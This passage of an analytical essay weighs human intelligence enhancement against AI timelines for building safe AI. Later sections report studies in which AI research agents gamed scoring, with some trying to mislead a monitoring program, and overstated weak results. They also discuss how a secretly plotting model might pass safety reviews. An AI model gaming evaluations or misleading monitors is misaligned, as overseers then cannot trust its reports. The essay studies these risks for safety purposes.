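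| *How to Make Superbabies*, on the company Heliospect | 3 to 7 points, depending on the number of embryos | None reported |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | At most about 6 points from ten | A critic's calculation, independent of the companies |

Enthusiasts and critics therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The critic's upper limit of 6 points nearly equals the gain implied by Herasight's uncorrected data.

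Real clinics would achieve less than any of these figures, because many patients have few embryos and the best one may not survive freezing or lead to a birth. The independent writer Gwern Branwen modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from two groups of IVF patients. Selecting from ten embryos using the best score available in 2016 could in theory gain about 3 points, but the expected gain was only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the new score is as good as its makers claim, the same patients might gain between one and two points.

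Outcomes also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average intelligence who choose from ten embryos using a score that accounts for 15 percent of the variation in IQ. Their child would have an expected IQ of about 106, but roughly a one-in-four chance of falling below the population average. The scores work less well for people without European ancestry, because most people in the original studies had European ancestry. Herasight's score kept about 66 percent of its predictive strength among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American sample was small.

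Carmi Lab warns that selecting for IQ could also raise the risk of autism or anorexia, because some of the variants that affect IQ also affect those conditions. Herasight's researchers looked for this in the American children and found no increase in autistic traits. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined breast-cancer scores, found only modest differences between embryos and advised against routine screening. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and that few rules require companies to disclose the science behind their tests. According to Branwen, the first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in mid-2020, so no one can yet compare the predictions with the adult abilities of children chosen this way.

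None of these gains comes close to what the enhancement-first route needs. Dai wanted many more people with an IQ of 180 or above. If a million children each gained seven points, we would still expect fewer than one of them to reach 180, assuming a normal distribution. Selection might make a country's scientists slightly better on average, but it would not produce a team of people as capable as von Neumann.

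### More embryos and more generations

The shortage of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection. Biologists hope to turn skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which would let a couple create hundreds or thousands of embryos. With Herasight's score, the top-scoring embryo of a thousand would average about 15 IQ points more than a random sibling. Branwen thinks 15 to 30 points might be possible in practice, at a cost that rises with each embryo tested.

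Selection becomes much more powerful if the embryos can have offspring of their own without first growing up. In iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman first described in its current form in 2009, a laboratory would

1. score a group of embryos and choose the best;
2. take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm;
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
4. repeat the process, and implant embryos only from the final round.

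Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each round might take six months or less. Twenty generations of selective breeding would then fit into ten years, and no child would be born until the end.

Suppose each round selects the best of ten embryos, using a score as accurate as Herasight's. The first round would add about 7 IQ points. Later rounds would add less, because selection reduces the genetic differences between embryos and the score becomes less accurate as repeated recombination separates its marker variants from the variants that affect intelligence. Five rounds would therefore add at most about 35 points. Reaching an IQ of 180 from an average starting point would take at least eleven rounds, or more than five years.

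Nobody knows whether the prediction would hold that far. In the general population, the part of IQ that Herasight's score predicts has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A rise of 80 points would put the children about twelve standard deviations above the mean score, far beyond anyone researchers have tested it on. The variants' effects might no longer simply add up, or variants that are harmless in small numbers might cause illness when many are combined. Branwen lists the effects of such large changes as unknown. A cautious programme would therefore have to stop after a few rounds, raise some children and see how they developed, which would add many years.

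There are also practical obstacles. The process needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, and the children would be less closely related to the people who raised them. Branwen estimates that the first batch of embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million, although the programme could spread the cost over many children. *Iterated embryo selection*, a forum encyclopedia entry, identifies turning embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm as the main technical barrier. It cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median forecast for the first birth from eggs or sperm made this way is 2033. Iterated selection requires laboratories to make both eggs and sperm reliably, many times over, so 2033 is an optimistic starting date. Branwen expects the technique to take more than ten years and possibly several decades.

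Cloning would require no knowledge of genes. Branwen estimates that clones of the world's most able people would average 45 to 60 points above the mean, after allowing for the part of the donors' ability that came from luck and upbringing. Cloning could multiply existing talent but not exceed it. Many jurisdictions forbid it, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human. Branwen doesn't expect it to happen on any significant scale.

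### Editing many genes at once

Selection can only choose among variants the parents or donors already have, whereas gene editing could insert the best variant known at every position. An answer in *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence*, a forum discussion, claims that a few hundred edits to a single cell could produce someone smarter than any human who has ever lived, provided people knew which variants to change. If 200 edits added 80 IQ points, each would add 0.4 points on average.

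It is hard to know which variants to change, because DNA passes from parent to child in long stretches, and a variant with no effect on the brain is often inherited with a neighbour that has one. A polygenic score can use either variant, since an embryo that inherits one usually inherits both, but an edit has to change the one that affects the brain. A score that is good enough for selection may therefore be a poor guide to editing. Branwen adds that each edit risks damaging the cell and that current methods can't make more than a few different edits at once.

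In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) considered what would happen if these problems were solved. According to the abstract, experts predict that editing many variants in embryos will become feasible within three decades. The paper's calculations, which concern disease rather than intelligence, show that changing a relatively small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of conditions such as coronary artery disease. A reply in the same issue of *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), objected that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain.

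That objection is even stronger for intelligence. A parent whose child faces a high risk of a serious disease might accept some danger from editing, but a healthy embryo has more to lose. Any mistake would also pass to the child's descendants. The calculations assume that researchers know the right variants and can change them cleanly, and both assumptions are further from being true for IQ than for disease.

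Heritable editing is also illegal in much of the world. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, a critical response to the *Nature* paper, says that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit creating children from embryos or reproductive cells whose DNA has been altered. But Carmi Lab reports that choosing among unaltered embryos is legal, at least in the United States. Iterated selection changes no gene directly, so a ban on editing might not cover it, though rules about laboratory-grown eggs and sperm could. A ban can't make editing impossible, and edited embryos had led to live births by 2019. But a programme to raise a generation of researchers would have to run for decades and would be very hard to keep secret, so it would need a government that openly permitted it.

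### Enhancing people who are already adults

A method that worked on adults would avoid the two-decade wait, and researchers could see within months whether it worked.

Gene editing is harder to scale to adults because an embryo begins as one cell, while an adult brain contains tens of billions of neurons. The LessWrong user who called a super-genius "almost trivial" to create from an edited embryo considered editing adults extremely unpromising, because it would probably have to alter billions of cells. Many of the relevant genes may also have had their effect while the brain was developing, in which case changing them later would do little. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that when people grow new connections between neurons after a brain injury, the wrong connections can make things worse. No one has yet raised a healthy adult's intelligence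 by editing genes.

Brain–computer interfaces read signals from neurons and sometimes send signals back. Some people hope they could connect several brains, or a brain and a computer, closely enough for the combination to think better than any of its parts could alone. According to a guess in the same LessWrong answer, this would need about as much bandwidth as the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. By the answer's estimate, the implants made by the company Neuralink have about 100,000 times too little bandwidth. If bandwidth doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 33 years.

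The comparison is rough, and a smaller link might still be useful. Another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview thinks he underrates these devices. But higher bandwidth wouldn't by itself make anyone more intelligent. A person who could send data to a computer a thousand times faster than by typing would still have to decide what to ask and judge whether the answer made sense. So far, there is no evidence that these implants raise intelligence, and no sound basis for predicting when they might.

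### Running a brain as software

Whole brain emulation could also skip childhood, since the software would begin with an adult's knowledge. Running the software faster or in many copies wouldn't by itself make it more intelligent than the original person.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, reviewed twenty years of progress towards this goal. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. According to the executive summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, scientists need to be able to do three things:

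- record the activity of a brain;
- map its wiring;
- build a computer model that behaves in the same way.

All three are necessary because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but doesn't fully determine how strongly they affect one another or how the connections change with experience.

The main shortage in brain emulation is data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. Faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. But a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about a million times as many.

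The cost of mapping a brain's wiring gives a sense of how far there is to go. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research foundation, for the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Taking the images would require about 20 electron microscopes running for five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. People would then have to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron, which would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At the same rate, correcting a map of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

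No one would do it that way. Better software could take over most of the correction, which would cut costs enormously. So the schedule for emulation depends on progress in AI. A halt to advanced AI might still allow narrow programs that trace neurons, but it could slow the work if it also restricted the hardware or general methods those programs use.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as probably a few decades away. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview cited a more optimistic 48 percent chance by 2039 from the prediction market Manifold. Someone replied that this is weak evidence, because people wait so long for winnings on distant events that they do better to bet on something else. The Allen Institute's estimate deserves more weight, though it is also a judgement about technology that doesn't exist.

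*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes two uses of emulations. They might reduce the risk from the first superintelligence, but only if they arrive before it or at about the same time. They might also take part in a long reflection afterwards, for which arriving late would matter much less.

### The two clocks

A reader of *New cause area*, a forum post that argues for funding human intelligence amplification, estimated that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. An embryo chosen this autumn would be born in 2027 and become a researcher between 2047 and 2052. Very able children sometimes start early, but even one who began serious research at sixteen would not start until 2043.

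The earliest date for AI comes from OpenAI (September 2026), which set a target in *Research acceleration* of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said it had already built what it calls an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Companies have reasons to sound ambitious, so the target is not a neutral forecast. An automated researcher might help to build a superintelligence but would not necessarily be one.

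In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has to meet a stricter test. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), in which the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The forecasts are for a demanding kind of AGI, one that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. They also assume that it arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80 percent. The median year splits that probability in half, so the figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of such a system by 2050.

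The panel's date may be too late. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the same institute, says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks can overstate what AI does in ordinary work, so these results are a reason to move the panel's date earlier, not to replace it with OpenAI's.

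| Year | Advanced AI | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | | Birth of children chosen as embryos today |
| 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher; Metaculus median for weakly general AI | Those children are one year old |
| 2032 | Metaculus median for the first general AI system | They are five |
| 2033 | | Metaculus median for the first birth from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells |
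| 2047 | Median superforecaster's date for AGI | The children chosen today are 20 |
| 2050 | Median expert's date for AGI | They are 23 |
| 2055 | | End of the three decades predicted for editing many genes |
| 2056 to 2064 | | First researchers from iterated selection, if it works by 2033 |
| 2075 to 2080 | | First researchers from edited embryos, if editing takes the full three decades |

(The range for iterated selection assumes five to eleven rounds of six months each, followed by 20 to 25 years of growing up.)

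Enhanced children who could arrive in time for the later AI forecasts would have gained only a few IQ points, and the methods that might produce much larger gains would come too late even for those forecasts. If the first general AI system appears in 2032, iterated selection would be at least 24 years late, and the enhanced researchers would then need more time to do the work. An emulation or a treatment for adults could in principle arrive sooner, but no one can give a defensible estimate of when.

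Benson-Tilsen argues that speeding up research so that enhancement arrives ten years earlier would still meaningfully reduce existential risk if AI is 40 or 50 years away. That possibility deserves real weight on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, since its panel gave roughly a 60 percent chance that AGI under a demanding definition would arrive after 2050 or not at all. It deserves much less weight on Metaculus's figures.

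AI could speed up the laboratory stages by finding causal variants or better ways to grow eggs, but it couldn't shorten childhood by nearly as much. Even if a laboratory perfected iterated selection next year, the children would still be at school on the dates most of these forecasts give. Enhancing humans first would therefore require halting AI development for decades, unless AI progresses much more slowly than Metaculus forecasts.

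## Would enhanced people build safer AI?

A halt lasting decades makes sense only if the enhanced people who eventually take over would do much better than today's researchers. That depends on four claims about them:

- They would solve the technical problem of building a Friendly AI more often.
- They would be more likely to notice when they hadn't solved it.
- They would want what is good for humanity in general.
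- Competition wouldn't push them into launching too early.

A team could meet the first condition and fail the others. Its engineers might be far better at designing machines than anyone alive today and still launch a fatal one, because they were overconfident or feared a rival was about to launch first.

### Knowing when a solution is wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares make the current case for this route in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people are nowhere near solving the alignment problem, though they don't consider it unsolvable. They also think that, at our level of ability, believing one has a solution is weak evidence of having one. Their example is the alchemists, who were often sure they had learned to turn lead into gold. Actually knowing how, which became possible with nuclear physics, should feel different from mistakenly believing you know,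 but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference.

Science usually survives this weakness because experiments eventually expose the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could measure its effect on satellite clocks. They hope that people one or two steps beyond him would catch themselves rationalizing and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident.

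tsvibt adds that careful builders need this kind of foresight more than careless ones do. People who merely want a powerful AI can build one weak system after another and learn from each failure. People who want a Friendly superintelligence have to get the first dangerous one right. Bostrom reasoned similarly about cognitive enhancement in his 2014 book, since an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from it.

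A simple model shows how much judgement matters. Suppose a team keeps producing designs until it finds one it believes is sound, then launches it. The team accepts every sound design but rejects only some unsound ones.

| Team | Designs that are sound | Unsound designs it catches | Chance that the launched AI is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present ability | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More skilled | 50% | 30% | 59% |
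| Better at judging | 20% | 90% | 71% |
| Both | 50% | 90% | 91% |

The team with better judgement does better than the more skilled team, although its ideas are no better than the present team's. But it goes through an average of 3.6 designs before launching, compared with 1.2 for the more skilled team, so good judgement helps most when nobody is racing to launch.

### Does judgement improve with intelligence?

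There is good evidence that very high ability leads to more technical achievement. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since the 1970s, found that even within the top 1 percent, those with higher test scores at about 13 were more likely to earn doctorates and patents. But a patent examiner or a failed experiment can reveal an inventor's mistake, so the study provides little evidence about how often very able people are right when nobody can check their work.

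The evidence on judgement is less encouraging. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on the tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinions. In one experiment, they told people about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78 percent wanted the United States to ban it. They told a second group the same thing about an American car on German roads, and only 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. People above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it.

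Other results are closer to an AI researcher's situation. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. Stanovich and colleagues found this kind of bias on all 15 issues they tested, and more intelligent people were no less biased on any of them. In an interview for Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, Stanovich said that intelligence also doesn't protect against the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice biases more readily in others than in oneself.

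Intelligence helps with some kinds of rational thinking. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found that rationality and intelligence are related, partly because both draw on the ability to control one's attention. *Does it make sense to talk about "rational people"?*, a summary of the research, reports that the best forecasters score well above average on IQ tests. It also reports that people with higher IQs avoid some common errors more often, though many biases show no relationship with IQ.

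Stanovich and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. More intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside when told to, but no more likely than anyone else to do so unprompted. When told to, for example, they are better at seeing that "cigarettes are good for the health" follows logically from the premises that everything people smoke is healthy and that people smoke cigarettes.

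So an enhanced team might judge its own work much better if its institution required it to, for instance by making researchers review every safety argument as though a rival had written it. Without such rules, these studies give little reason to expect the improvement Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. They can't rule it out at levels of ability far above any student's, though, because most of them tested university students, who cover a fairly narrow range.

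Enhancing intelligence could produce more people with both exceptional intelligence and exceptional judgement, even if it didn't improve anyone's judgement. If the two traits are unrelated, about four of the roughly 400 people alive today with an IQ of 180 or more are also in the top 1 percent for judgement. A programme that produced 10,000 people with IQs that high would yield about 100 who were exceptional in both. Someone would still have to identify them, and no test of judgement is as well established as the IQ test.

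### Would better people resist the race?

Highly able people already build frontier AI, and many of them, including the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, have heard the public warnings about extinction. *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that talented people keep joining the field despite these warnings, and that children with enhanced intelligence would grow up hearing the same warnings and seeing the same large salaries on offer.

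A commenter there estimated that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter concluded that strategic competence may have little to do with intelligence. The estimate gives that conclusion some support, but some of those people have presumably considered the risk and think it is small, or would rather do something else.

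tsvibt expects much more intelligent researchers to respond differently, because a danger feels more real to people who understand it. A person who knows how viruses spread will recoil from a contaminated needle, although the virus is invisible. He also thinks it would be harder for today's researchers to keep up their morale if a large number of people who were obviously smarter, and who understood AI better, nearly all told them to stop. But smokers discount the harm of their own smoke however intelligent they are, and a researcher with a career and a fortune in AI has at least as strong a motive to look away.

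Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the AI race first, so their plan relies on enhancement only to improve people's skill, judgement and values, not to help them resist competitive pressure.

Their argument is stronger on values. They call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everybody else, and modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions. The enhanced researchers would only have to be able to design a superintelligence, not become one and stay sane in the process. That is a large advantage over a machine whose motives nobody understands, but ordinary human motives include ambition. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They would reduce the risk by starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution.

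### How enhancement could backfire

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen collects reasons why raising human intelligence might increase the danger from AI. He supports enhancement and doesn't accept many of these reasons, but he wanted to test his own view.

The most serious concern is that enhancing human intelligence might help AI research more than it helps safety. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes large training runs, which scale up ideas that already work, from basic research, which looks for new ones. More intelligence would speed up basic research the most because it depends on difficult ideas. Basic research is also hard to regulate, since people can do it with ordinary computers and conversation. Extra intelligence would speed up regulation less, because regulation depends more on explaining the danger, persuading officials and negotiating treaties.

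Alignment research may also benefit less from extra people. In ordinary AI research, a new training method can be combined with many existing designs, so thousands of people can work in parallel. In alignment, progress often means learning why a whole class of solutions can't work, and everyone has to understand those results before they can contribute. Benson-Tilsen suggests alignment benefits mainly from a few extremely intelligent people, while ordinary AI research also benefits from many moderately smarter people. If so, giving a whole population 10 extra IQ points could be worse than doing nothing.

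If enhancement sped up research on Friendly and unfriendly AI equally, it would not change which came first. Suppose an unfriendly AI would take 40 years to build and a Friendly one 60. If enhancement doubled the speed of all research, they would take 20 and 30 years, so the unfriendly AI would still come first, and 20 years sooner than without enhancement. A halt on dangerous work could change the order if alignment research continued, but only if governments could enforce the halt against more capable opponents.

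Research on the brain also risks leading to brain-like AI first. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 27*, reports Bostrom's doubts about three supposed advantages of emulations. People understand how human minds behave but wouldn't know how a modified emulation would. An emulation might inherit human values, but copying a brain well enough for it to do useful work may be easier than copying its values, and human values aren't always kind. Finally, emulations might slow the transition to superintelligence, which could make it easier to control but would leave more groups competing for power.

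If people built emulations first and AI later, they would have to survive both transitions. Suppose that building AI directly carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and that emulations carry a 10 percent risk of their own. If emulations then cut the risk from AI to 30 percent, the combined risk would be 37 percent. If they cut it only to 35 percent, the combined risk would be 41.5 percent, and building AI directly would be safer. If, in the 37 percent case, there were also a one-in-three chance that emulation research produced brain-like AI first, with a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk would rise to about 45 percent.

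Grace reports two considerations that favour emulation. A leading emulation project might extend its lead far enough to develop AI without interference from rivals. Emulation also looks better to people who are pessimistic about ordinary humans learning to control a superintelligence. That pessimism is also a reason to favour embryo selection, which avoids the risk of brain-like AI because it doesn't teach anyone how a brain works.

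Wide and narrow access to enhancement both carry risks. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would have to be widely available, because limiting it to a chosen few would be impractical and would justifiably cause conflict. But wide access would let AI companies recruit enhanced people too. Narrow access would concentrate power in a small community whose members might share the same mistakes, trust themselves too much and persuade everyone else to let them build AI. A government might also rush its AI programme if a rival had enhancement and refused to share it.

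Supporters can answer part of this. tsvibt argues that technology available to everyone strengthens the majority who want to restrain reckless people. He also thinks that millions of geniuses working on cancer and ageing would leave people with less reason to gamble on AI. The second argument applies more to patients and voters than to companies or armies, which would still want an advantage over their rivals.

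Finally, enhancement might change people's values, even if it left their basic emotions intact. The parents most willing to use a new and controversial technology might be unusually ready to break rules, and might raise their children to be the same. If other people persecuted those children, they might grow up with little loyalty to society. Benson-Tilsen also worries about raising the abilities that IQ tests measure without raising wisdom. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

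These dangers vary by programme. A few thousand people with very large intelligence gains, growing up in ordinary families during an enforced halt to AI development, would do little to speed up AI and could greatly help alignment. A general rise in intelligence during a race to build AI would have nearly the opposite effect.

### Using AI as the abler researcher

When people first debated enhancement, nobody had an AI that could do useful alignment research. Developers now have such AI, which gives them another source of extra ability without having to wait for enhanced children to grow up.

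Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic on ten known faults, including deception, flattery of the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel on a small language model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, using the scores to plan their next attempts.

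Three to five public tests measured each fault. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on those tests, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 percent. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents couldn't copy a stronger model's behaviour or see the test questions.

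For all ten faults, the best method also improved performance on a test the agents didn't know about. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Methods developed against only one test didn't generalize this way, which suggests that the variety of tests matters a lot.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid each person $150 an hour.

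This comparison exaggerates the difference in ability. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't see results or revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts per fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct contest. The result is good evidence that agents can search through ideas cheaply, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas.

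In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and 50 attempts, the model scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This setup is closer to what the long-run plan requires, since each generation of AI would have to help align a more capable one. But people had already identified the ten faults, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks.

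### The work that tests can't score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a harder kind of problem, the central questions of two unpublished papers. They gave an agent six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power to answer each question. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

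Both were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out many of the same problems the human authors later raised, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

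Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. But a second run with a different company's model failed in similar ways. The main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which also produced Anthropic's ten successes, so the difference in results comes largely from the task. The model does well when a program can score each attempt, but badly when it has to judge for itself whether an answer is good enough.

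Alignment research contains a lot of that second kind of work. In *Alignment is not solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike is optimistic about getting around this. He suggests training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try many things, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments. He also argues that even if people still had to make the difficult choices, they could achieve much more with the engineering automated. That point is convincing. But repeating an experiment only guards against flukes. If the experiment measures the wrong thing, it will produce the same misleading result each time.

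### Trusting the helper

Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan is circular. An AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, so people would need to have aligned it already. They add that nobody can train an AI specifically to solve alignment, because nobody has correct answers to train it on or a reliable way to check its solutions.

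Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even if the AI had no hidden aims. They focus on the final judgement that the next, more capable AI is safe. That judgement depends on indirect evidence because people can't test a potentially catastrophic system by releasing it.

Their main example is a set of ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe. Suppose people initially see an even chance that the model is secretly plotting against them, and each paper has a 50 percent chance of failing to detect a plot. If the papers are independent, the chance that a plotting model passes all ten is about one in a thousand. But suppose they all share one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, and if it is false, all ten will be reassuring whether or not the model is plotting.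 Then the chance that the model is plotting is still about 17 percent after all ten papers. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper is correct on its own terms.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why such errors may be harder to find in an AI's work than in a person's. Each reason might also apply to the work of enhanced researchers.

| Source of hidden errors | AI researchers | Enhanced people |
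|---|---|---|
| Pressure to please reviewers | Strong, if developers train them on reviewers' approval | Weaker, though careers also depend on approval |
| Unfamiliar mistakes | Likely, because they think differently from people | Less likely, because their brains are similar to ours |
| Shared mistakes | Likely, because many copies share the same training | Less likely, unless they form a close community |
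| Too much work to check | Likely, because they can produce it very quickly | Less likely |
| Arguments that reviewers can't follow | Likely, as the AI becomes more capable | Likely, if the reviewers are unenhanced |

The last row means that governments and the public would have to take enhanced researchers on trust too. They would have better grounds for doing so, since people have long judged one another's characters and built institutions to limit one another's power. But they haven't had to do this with people far more intelligent than everyone else.

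Anthropic's study offers some evidence about how AI helpers behave. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The true rate could be higher than 2.4 percent, because the count includes only what the monitor caught, and the final reviewer of suspicious cases was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might tamper with the evaluation itself.

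### From two routes to three

AI assistance is a new version of the direct route, because people of present ability would still choose the tests and decide when to launch. But the enhancement-first route must then be compared with AI-assisted research as well as with launching today. Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of success, and enhanced researchers would have a 70 percent chance in 50 years. Waiting for them would be a proportional gain of 40 percent. If present researchers with AI assistants could reach 65 percent in five years, waiting another 45 years would be a gain of only about 8 percent.

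That 65 percent has to be real, however. If AI assistants removed only the faults that people can measure, confidence would rise faster than safety, and people might launch believing the risk was 5 percent when it was actually 30. Enhanced people would help most with this problem, by judging whether to believe the tests and arguments. They would add much less on tasks that agents can already do for $4 an hour.

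Yudkowsky and Soares also think that AI limited to biotechnology might speed up human enhancement, and a halt could forbid more capable AI systems while letting researchers keep using existing ones. Without a halt, AI systems are probably the only researchers more capable than today's that could arrive in time to help, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust them.

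## Could AI be held back for long enough?

Enhancing human intelligence first requires halting AI development for decades. If iterated embryo selection works by 2033 and the first researchers it produces start work between 2056 and 2064, a halt that began in 2027 would have to last 29 to 37 years before they started, and then until they had built a Friendly AI.

A halt's chance of lasting that long depends heavily on its yearly risk of collapse. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of lasting 30 years is 74 percent. At 3 percent it is 40 percent, and at 5 percent it is 21 percent.

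### How Yudkowsky came to favour a ban

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it far easier to fund a careful AI project than to achieve a global political change, but he now wants the political change. Much of the history behind this reversal came out in 2025, when Wei Dai reopened their old dispute in a LessWrong post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. A participant in the discussion posted a timeline that an AI research tool had compiled from MIRI's publications. The timeline's quotations are second-hand, so the exact dates and wording may be inaccurate.

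Yudkowsky had changed his mind before. He co-founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw them very differently. MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003.

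For roughly the next decade, the plan was for MIRI or a similar project to build the first Friendly AI. "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us," Yudkowsky said in a video posted online in 2011. In 2013 he and Muehlhauser agreed on a softer mission statement, under which MIRI would build a Friendly AI only "as necessary".

MIRI then lowered its technical target from an AI that would look after the whole future to one that could do a single large task and so stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The idea dates from 2015 in the compiled timeline, while one participant remembers a deliberate switch around 2016. In that participant's account, once the limited AI had made the world safe, a team of people, probably running as emulations, would solve the full problem of Friendly AI. Enhancement was therefore already back in the plan, though it would follow a limited AI rather than a ban.

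The smaller target also proved too hard. By the end of 2020, MIRI's senior staff had concluded that its confidential research had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI made an international halt its main objective and prioritized policy and public communication over research. tsvibt describes Yudkowsky as now favoring human intelligence enhancement once the world has delayed AI, and calls that delay unstable.

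According to Dai, MIRI gave up its old plan mainly because alignment turned out harder than it had hoped. But Yudkowsky has also become more hopeful about politics. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that stopping the race isn't impossible and "might not even be all that hard".

### Was the old plan bad from the start?

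Dai argues that MIRI's plan of around 2013 would have been a mistake even if alignment had been easy. The plan relied on new and disputed philosophy about values. It would have given a few people power over the whole world, which most of the world would have refused if asked. A small team could also miss hidden flaws in its design, so it could never be confident enough to launch. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was careful, and launching anyway would have been reckless.

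His last argument is that the plan drew others into the race. Shane Legg first heard of the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel.

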